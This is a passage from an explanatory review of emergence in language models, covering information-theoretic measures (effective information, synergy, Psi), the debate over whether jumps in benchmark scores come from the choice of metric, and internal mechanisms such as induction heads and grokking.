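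The main criticism is that this result depends on the assumed distribution of interventions. Setting each state equally often gives state 4 a quarter of the interventions in the detailed description but half of them in the merged one. If state 4 also gets half of the interventions in the detailed description, and states 1, 2 and 3 share the other half equally, the detailed effective information is also 1 bit and the gain disappears. No system shows a gain when the interventions are the same at both levels, because a summary cannot carry more information than the detail it is computed from.

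Eberhardt and Lee (2022) add in *Causal Emergence* that interventions on the large-scale variables are ambiguous. In the altered three-state system, for example, setting the system to X could mean setting it to A or to B, which lead to C with different probabilities. They also show that the order in which one leaves out variables and merges states can change the result.

In reply, *Consilience in Causation* (2025) tested a range of measures of causation with different distributions of interventions. It found cases of causal emergence with every measure, most strongly where the small-scale behaviour was noisy, so the effect is not peculiar to one formula. But all of these measures require choosing a distribution, and in the four-state system that choice determines whether there is any gain. A claim of causal emergence is therefore incomplete without a reason for the chosen distribution.

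A change in effective information also doesn't show whether a summary is closed. Merging A and B in the original three-state system gives a closed summary, but effective information falls from 0.27 bits to 0.12. If state 1 of the four-state system had a 1% chance of moving to state 4, the merged description would no longer be closed, but merging would still raise effective information from 0.80 bits to 0.98. Anyone who wants a summary that replaces the detail should therefore test for closure directly.

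### Synergy and the score Psi

A third approach takes literally the saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, starts with several sources, such as the parts of a system, and a target that one wants to predict. With two sources it splits their joint information about the target into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

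Information decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into redundancy, unique information and synergy. Redundancy is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergy only from both together. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergy about an outcome that matters for the task.

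The exclusive-or of two fair bits is the standard example of synergy. The output is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Knowing only one input leaves both outputs equally likely, so each input alone provides 0 bits of information about the output. Together the inputs determine the output, so they provide 1 bit. All of this information is synergy, because none of it is redundant or unique to one input.

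Most cases are less clear, because the measurable information gives only three equations for the four unknown amounts. Solving them requires a definition of redundancy, and the results depend on which one is chosen. A common choice is the smaller of the two amounts that the sources provide separately. For the AND of two fair bits, which is 1 only if both are 1, each bit provides 0.31 bits of information about the output and the pair provides 0.81. This definition therefore gives a redundancy of 0.31 and a synergy of 0.50.

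Riedl and Rosas also describe a method that defines synergy as the most information one can reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. For AND, the best one can do is reveal whether the inputs differ. If they do, the output must be 0, and if they don't, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The gate's synergy is therefore 0.31 bits by this definition, compared with 0.50 by the other. Theorists have proposed many definitions, but none can have all the properties they want because some of those properties are incompatible.

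When this is applied to emergence, the sources are the parts' present states and the target is something about the system's future. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this kind, and Riedl and Rosas describe three tests.

The test of emergence capacity calculates how much synergistic information the present states of each pair of parts provide about the pair's joint future. Researchers commonly take the median over all pairs. The test does not require a proposed macro variable, but it can detect synergy only between two parts.

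The unique information criterion requires a proposed macro variable to have information about the system's future that the individual parts do not have. Riedl and Rosas consider it the most rigorous test, but applying it takes the full statistics of the small-scale behaviour.

The practical criterion is easier to calculate. It compares how well V predicts itself with how well the parts predict V one at a time:

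Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later)

A positive Psi (Ψ) indicates that V's ability to predict itself exceeds the sum of what the parts can explain.

Suppose two bits change at random at every step but keep their parity, so they stay equal if they started equal and different if they started different. Let V be the parity. Its current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, and neither of the two bits alone gives any, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Riedl and Rosas warn against reading a positive score as synergy when the subtracted terms are close to zero, as they are here. In this example, however, the decomposition shows that the information is synergistic, because the parity is the exclusive-or of the two bits.

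Suppose that the two bits are always identical and never change, and let V be their shared value. V again predicts itself perfectly, but each bit also predicts V perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Synergy can be present even when Ψ is negative, because Ψ subtracts the same redundant information once for every part that has it. For example, a system could combine two random bits whose parity stays constant with three identical bits that never change. If V records both the parity and the shared value, it predicts 2 bits about itself and the three identical bits each predict 1 bit of V, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though the first pair has one bit of synergy.

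For the two identical bits alone, each bit provides 1 bit of information about the future, and the two together also provide 1 bit. Since the second bit adds nothing to the first, the second bit's unique information and the synergy must both be zero under any definition of redundancy, provided that no amount in the decomposition is negative.

### A closed summary with no synergy

The shared value of two identical, unchanging bits is a perfectly closed summary. It halves the description and predicts its own future with certainty, and looking at the separate bits would add nothing. It meets the closure standard for emergence but not the synergy standard. Rosas is an author of both standards, and the 2024 work on closure acknowledges that emergence can be characterised in other ways.

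Every summary in the following table is closed. The changes in effective information are calculated by setting all states at each level equally often. For the identical bits, the calculation includes only the two states that occur.

| System | Summary | Change in effective information (bits) | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states A, B, C | A and B merged | −0.14 | no separate parts |
| Four states, with 1, 2 and 3 mixing at random | 1, 2 and 3 merged | +0.19 | no separate parts |
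| Two random bits that keep their parity | parity | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical bits that never change | shared value | 0 | −1 |

The disagreement extends beyond toy systems to cases such as an idealised magnet, in which all N atoms point the same way, up or down, and stay that way. Their shared direction is a closed summary, and a physicist would call the magnetisation a textbook case of emergence. But any single atom reveals that direction, so there is no synergy, and Ψ = 1 − N. A definition that requires synergy therefore excludes this kind of order.

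If emergence means a reduced description that still predicts, closure is the property to test. Synergy is closer to the idea that a whole has something its parts lack, so it may be the better measure of whether a group can do what no member can. But finding synergy does not show that the system has a simple large-scale theory.

### What limits the measures in practice

Synergy depends on what one counts as a part. The two random bits that keep their parity have one bit of synergy when the parts are the first bit and the second bit. The first bit and the parity contain the same information as that pair, so they can be used as the parts instead. The synergy is then zero, because the parity's future can be predicted from the parity alone. Closure does not change under this relabelling, because it depends only on the system's states and on which of them the summary merges. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge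 that their theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy. In a language model, a part could be a single neuron or a whole layer.

The definition of redundancy can lead to a finding of emergence even where nothing interacts. Two fair coins that lie untouched on a table each provide 1 bit about the pair's future, and together they provide 2. Under the minimum rule, the redundancy is 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. The coins therefore pass the test of emergence capacity, although the natural reading is that each has 1 bit of unique information. Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources and advise checking results with a second definition.

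The number of terms also grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas treat the full decomposition as intractable for six or more sources. Researchers who study larger systems usually calculate the synergy of pairs, or a single figure for the balance between synergy and redundancy. They have applied the method in these ways to the components of language models and to groups of AI agents.

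Measuring only pairs can miss the effect entirely. Suppose three bits change at random but the parity of all three stays the same. The current state of any pair doesn't help predict that pair's next state, so the emergence capacity is zero for every pair. Psi is 1 for the same system when V is the parity, but a researcher has to think of using parity first.

Finding a good summary is no easier with the other measures. There are 5 ways to group three states and 115,975 ways to group ten, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) observes that most groupings describe a system's causal workings poorly. Estimates of mutual information from short records also tend to be too high, which inflates synergy. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend comparing the result with the score for data shuffled to remove any real connection between present and future.

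## Sudden jumps in language models' test scores

The evidence for emergent abilities came from graphs that plotted models' scores on a task against the models' scale. The research used none of the measures described above.

### What Wei and colleagues counted

Wei and colleagues gathered published results instead of training new models. The results came mainly from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models in the same family have much the same design but differ in size. Sizes ranged from 2.1 million parameters for the smallest LaMDA to 540 billion for the largest PaLM, which took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3.

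Wei and colleagues looked for tasks on which scores with few-shot prompting stay near random guessing and then rise well above it in larger models. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this pattern, rising from under 1% to 8% and then to 80% in the full model. Wei and colleagues say this ability emerges at 13 billion parameters, the size that scored 8%, and that addition with four or five digits emerges at 175 billion. Their other examples include unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian.

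One of their cases shows why a model's failure at one scale is weak evidence that a larger model will fail. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. The largest PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

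Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they help only large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It improved on direct answers only in models trained with about 10²³ floating-point operations or more. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon lowered that threshold by getting similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters.

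The largest source of examples was BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two researchers sorted 210 of these tests by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, no model beat guessing, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because scores did not depend on scale. The emergent tests had no obvious theme. Arithmetic, the source of the best-known example, had a fairly low share of them.

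Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, adds 51 entries from MMLU and 19 from other sources. The MMLU entries are subjects in a single exam, and scores on many of them rose together in the same few models, so the total is easy to mistake for a count of independent abilities.

Factors other than scale also mattered. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

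The graphs also had few points in the range where scores rose sharply. The Gopher family had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues report that its MMLU score rose from under 30% in the small models to 60% in the largest. These scores don't show whether performance would have jumped at some size in between or climbed steadily over the 40-fold increase in size.

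### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability p of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But if a test gives credit only for an exact answer, the model must get every token right. If the answer has k tokens and errors are independent, the probability of this is p^k. The average number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

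For an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% |

An improvement from 0.2 to 0.5 removes one and a half errors from the average answer but raises the exact-match score by only 3 percentage points. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 removes two errors and raises the score by 56 points.

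The same reasoning makes the rise in GPT-3's addition scores look less dramatic. If every sum had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, an overall score of 1% would mean it got 22% of digits right, 8% would mean 43%, and 80% would mean 93%. That is a fairly steady climb, since the last step covers a 13-fold increase in model size. The calculation is only an illustration, because errors in neighbouring digits are not independent.

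Multiple-choice tests have a different problem because they usually score a question 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while the most likely wrong option falls from 0.35 to 0.30, the score goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which some underlying quantity grows with the logarithm of scale and the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. This explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole exam, because an exam's average rises sharply only if many questions pass their thresholds at about the same scale.

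Schaeffer and colleagues give two further causes: the shortage of large models described above, and tests too small to detect rare successes. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 will produce a perfect five-token answer about once in 3,000 attempts, so on a test of a few hundred questions it will probably score zero and seem to lack the ability.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved much more steadily. With more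 test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^k predicts.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappeared. They point out that the edit-distance curves are uneven, and that the graph of accuracy with more test data uses a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. They are right that the rise is still large. But Schaeffer and colleagues were also arguing about predictability, and a steep curve can be predictable if its shape is known. The bigger weakness is that the test included only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which is too few to distinguish a smooth curve from one with a bend in it.

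Next, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. They reasoned that if emergent abilities were a property of the models, jumps should appear under any sensible metric. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of the 39 metrics in use. Of the cases that people had labelled emergent by hand, more than 92% used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics, since popular metrics will account for many jumps whatever the cause.

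To find jumps automatically, they used a score that divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues argue that a threshold of 100 on this score was too strict and that values above 20 should count. However, their own example of four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% has a score of only 8.5, which is below even the lower threshold, although most people would call it a jump. The score is therefore a poor way to measure how common jumps are.

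A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its scores had jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs got steadily more accurate as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The researchers got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose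 that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few jumps will appear by chance because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million. Their figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families multiply to roughly 90,000, which is still large enough to support their point.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, but explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have any. The experiments support this conclusion, which is more limited than the title suggests, but Schaeffer, the lead author, went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. He said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

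### Does a smoother score settle the matter?

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2022. They wrote that scoring by exact match can make steady progress look like emergence, and they checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. In all six, the loss on the correct answer was already falling with scale among small models whose scores were no better than chance. They still called the abilities emergent because they could not tell from the loss at what scale the score would rise.

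They also thought that metrics didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because three tasks in which models write out an answer still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this well by showing that a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate a change. BLEU, one of those metrics, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and combines the results by multiplying them, so an answer with no matching four-word run can score zero. In their simulations, BLEU rises sharply even when the error per token falls slowly.

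Another reply is that people often want an exactly right answer. Niroula, in notes on the dispute, cites Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Someone who needs a working program or a correct dose also gets little from an answer that is nearly right.

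This is a sound reason to keep reporting exact-match scores, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues. The score that users care about can jump while the probabilities behind it change smoothly. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei's first reason for taking emergence seriously is that people cannot easily predict it from smaller models. A smoother score removes that difficulty only if someone can use it to forecast the score that users care about.

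A smooth curve can also mislead, because a steadily improving loss on the correct answer does not always mean that a model is gradually learning the task. On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues checked, the loss at first fell for right and wrong options alike, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. These models were less overconfident but no better at telling right options from wrong ones. The probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose.

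### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of scale. A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more text. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, and tested the three main models at many points during training.

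Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suspect that scores on these four began to improve later because the tests are harder than the other eight, which involve tasks such as answering questions about a given passage.

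They then scored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that point as the models learned to spread their guesses evenly, which requires no knowledge of the subject. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and before the threshold the models' scores were only approaching 0.75 from above. The disappearance of LaMDA's jumps under the Brier score is therefore weaker evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' view than it first appears.

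Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. If L is the loss, η is the threshold and guessing counts as a score of 0, then:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f increases as L falls. To connect this with size, they used a scaling law for models trained on a fixed amount of data:

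L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

L∞ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and N₀ and a are constants. The score rises above 0 once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/a). A task can therefore look emergent with increasing model size, as Wei and colleagues observed, even though the threshold is in the loss.

The formula also shows why the critical size would be hard to guess, since a small error in estimating the threshold would lead to a very large error in the size. If a were 0.1, for example, halving the gap between η and L∞ would multiply the required number of parameters by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

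Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold, and the definition does not require f to be steep. Their result is good evidence that progress on some tasks has a distinct starting point, even under a continuous metric, but it does not show that models go from incompetent to competent almost at once.

The loss also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so 2.2 is not a universal constant, and the losses of models trained on different text are not directly comparable. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text. Among similar models, pre-training loss is a better guide than size, but it does not fully determine what a model can do.

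### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also stay flat because some questions get easier for models while others get harder. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the models below the jump had done on them. Their metric was again continuous, based on the correct option's share of the total probability a model gave to all the options.

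On the hardest questions, performance got worse as models grew and then improved, giving a U-shaped curve. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the average score barely changed. The average rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time.

Wu and Lo attribute the U-shape to misleading features that a model learns to use before it can solve the real task. One hard question asks which way heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "not", and 0.18 to the correct one. Making that mistake requires some knowledge of heat, so a model can do worse on the question while learning relevant facts.

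The account of the easy questions is less convincing. One is roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. Small models favoured the correct answer, 90%, but they may just have been biased towards it. Because Wu and Lo sorted questions by small models' results, their easiest group probably includes many questions that small models got right by luck. Performance on those would fall as models lost such biases.

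Cancellation also can't replace the other explanations. When Wu and Lo used the continuous metric, the curve for questions in Persian became smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the curves for MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

### In-context learning as the common cause

Most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list appeared in tests that used few-shot prompting. A model might therefore improve on many tasks at once because it had become better at using the examples in its prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with made-up words.

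Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning, together with memory and knowledge of language. They thought instruction tuning improved scores without producing real reasoning. If they are right, far fewer separate abilities appeared than researchers have listed as emergent, and there is less reason to worry that the next model might suddenly acquire dozens of unrelated skills.

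But this account doesn't explain how in-context learning itself develops, and small models are much worse at it than large ones. The account is also compatible with the argument about metrics, because a gradual improvement in using examples could still produce a jump in an exact-match score.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to newer models, and cite scores such as 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on school mathematics problems. High scores show that the low results of earlier models were not a lasting limit, but someone would have to repeat the experiment on recent models to find out where the ability came from.

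### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced evidence for both sides. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two large collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. On all 12 benchmarks, scores changed continuously with model size, and sometimes fell, without the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. This helps correct conclusions drawn from a few famous models. However, pooling models with different designs and training data would blur a threshold that each family reached at a different size, so the result doesn't rule out jumps within a family.

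Controlled training experiments have found sharper changes. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, in an experiment also described by Berti and colleagues. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the training text, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography thousands of times. They found a similar threshold in model size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them.

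*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear sharply when measured by the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. But probability can exaggerate a change even though it is a continuous metric. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps of 2.3, its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, and most of the rise comes in the last step. A sharp change in the loss itself, like the one Gu and colleagues found, is therefore stronger evidence against the mirage explanation than a sharp change in probability.

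Part of the disagreement may also come from drawing a curve through only one training run at each model size. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that runs differing only in their random starting values can either succeed or fail at a task.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* now turns these problems into a list of checks. Before claiming emergence, researchers should try a continuous score, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts and test prompts without examples. Few of the cases on the 2022 list have gone through all four checks.

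Recent reviews leave the question open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and gives most space to the argument that the jumps disappear under smoother metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. The second review's conclusion fits the evidence better. Nobody can yet say in general which jumps in test scores come from a real change in how a model works. More detailed scoring alone will not settle this, because a score measures only the model's output.

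## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

A jump in a test score would at least be a candidate for emergence in the complexity-science sense if the network acquired a new internal structure at the same time, much as iron acquires a magnetisation, and that structure explained the new ability.

Wei and colleagues' graphs compare finished models of different sizes. Most evidence about internal structure comes instead from studying checkpoints, which are copies of a single small model saved during training. A sudden change during training does not by itself imply a sudden change across model sizes.

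### Models that differ only in their random start

A number called the seed sets a network's random starting values and, usually, the random order of its training examples. Developers of large models normally train only one model at each size because each run is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the usual type of network for language models, with hundreds of seeds at each size.

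In their main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded on the longer sums and the rest failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 90% at a large size. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) of seeing only the large model succeed, and may conclude that the ability emerges at that size. The developer is equally likely to see only the small model fail, which would put the threshold at the medium size. In 15% of cases, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. With 100 models at each size, the developer would see a fairly steady rise in the success rate.

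The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. The split appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. The ability therefore required a minimum size, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Someone with one run per size could easily overestimate that minimum.

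Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, 80 times for each condition, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while the models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. Blind guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means a model did not answer in the required format. The experiment shows that learning a format can depend on luck, but is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning in large models trained from scratch.

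### Attention patterns that form suddenly

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and passes on information from them in proportion to the weights. An attention pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* traces several abilities to the formation of sparse attention patterns. The researchers used Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, a model saw a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned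 it earlier on average. Within a run, performance jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The researchers then gave the same text to the checkpoint from just before the jump, but replaced the attention patterns of some of its heads with those from just after the jump. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Some of these heads had formed recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the token the model needed to copy. The same method worked for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence should name next.

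This evidence is causal but limited. The researchers chose the 16 heads because changing them had the largest effects on that same piece of text. They also started from a model that was about to acquire the ability, so the test shows that attention patterns were the last thing the model lacked, but the ability may also depend on what the model had already learned. Different examples of one task also began to work at different times, although the heads involved overlapped far more than chance would predict.

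To find out why these patterns are hard to learn, the researchers built tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped abruptly each time the model found the right inputs for another output. Parity is pure synergy, so finding only two of the three inputs doesn't help. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once, which showed that the slow step was finding the pattern rather than computing the parity.

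Longer inputs made the search harder. In a task based on cellular automata, each cell depended on only three cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, however, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. More attention heads helped, perhaps because each head searches separately. If one head had a 5% chance of finding a pattern, 8 independent heads would have a 34% chance and 32 heads an 81% chance. The success rate would rise gradually with model size, as Zhao and colleagues found, even though each run either found the pattern or did not.

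### Induction heads and syntax

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If "tion" followed "atten" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "tion" the next time "atten" appears. This takes at least two heads. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

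*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of induction heads to a sharp improvement in in-context learning during training. The improvement did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also occurred in small models trained on different text. During the change, models got worse at predicting what followed a repeated token when the text continued differently than before, as expected from a copying mechanism. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that disabling the 1% or 3% of heads that best matched repeated text impaired few-shot learning in widely used large models.

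Since Wei and colleagues relied mostly on few-shot tests, induction heads are an obvious candidate for the internal change behind the abilities they listed. But induction heads can't be the whole explanation, because they also form in tiny models. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) reports them in a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the GPT-3 version that began to add three-digit numbers.

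Their model first learned which tokens often follow one another. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens, and the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same internal channels. Neither the heads' attention patterns nor the model's outputs yet showed any sign of the circuit, which formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000.

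In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found a similar sequence in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. They measured how accurately one could identify grammatically connected words from the model's attention patterns. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "nests" is connected to both other words. This accuracy rose abruptly at about the time the loss began to fall steeply, between training steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The changes were still sudden when the researchers used continuous metrics.

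They also penalised attention between grammatically connected words during training, and the model never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. This is evidence that the attention structure helps cause those abilities, although the penalty also kept the model from using words that it needed for other reasons. Rewarding such attention throughout training sped up early progress but made the final model worse, while suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps temporarily improved the model. The structure seems to compete with other useful ways of predicting words.

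### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training set and only much later learns to solve new examples. This differs from the sudden learning in Pythia and BERT, where the training loss itself drops. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

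Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, as on a clock face, and turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113 for several values of k. After combining the angles for a and b, it gives each possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the values of k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, and for other answers the terms partly cancel. The network relied on five values of k, or frequencies. Removing these reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. A weighted version of this formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

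With this knowledge, Nanda and colleagues could track progress that accuracy did not show. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, which indicates how well the circular method works alone, and the loss with those frequencies removed, which indicates how much the network depends on memorised answers. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed the memorised part. The jump came during this last stage, after the general method was in place. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the network does not need.

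The model therefore changed gradually inside, even though its accuracy jumped. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they knew the final algorithm, so they could use them to explain this jump but not to predict it.

### From training time to model size

Training speed may link jumps during training to jumps across model sizes. Suppose larger models acquire an ability after fewer steps, as the Pythia models did on average, and every model trains for the same number of steps. Small models will then finish training before the jump and large ones after it. A graph of the finished models will show a threshold in size, although the small models might have acquired the ability with more training. Because the timing also varies with the random seed, an average over many runs would show a more gradual rise.

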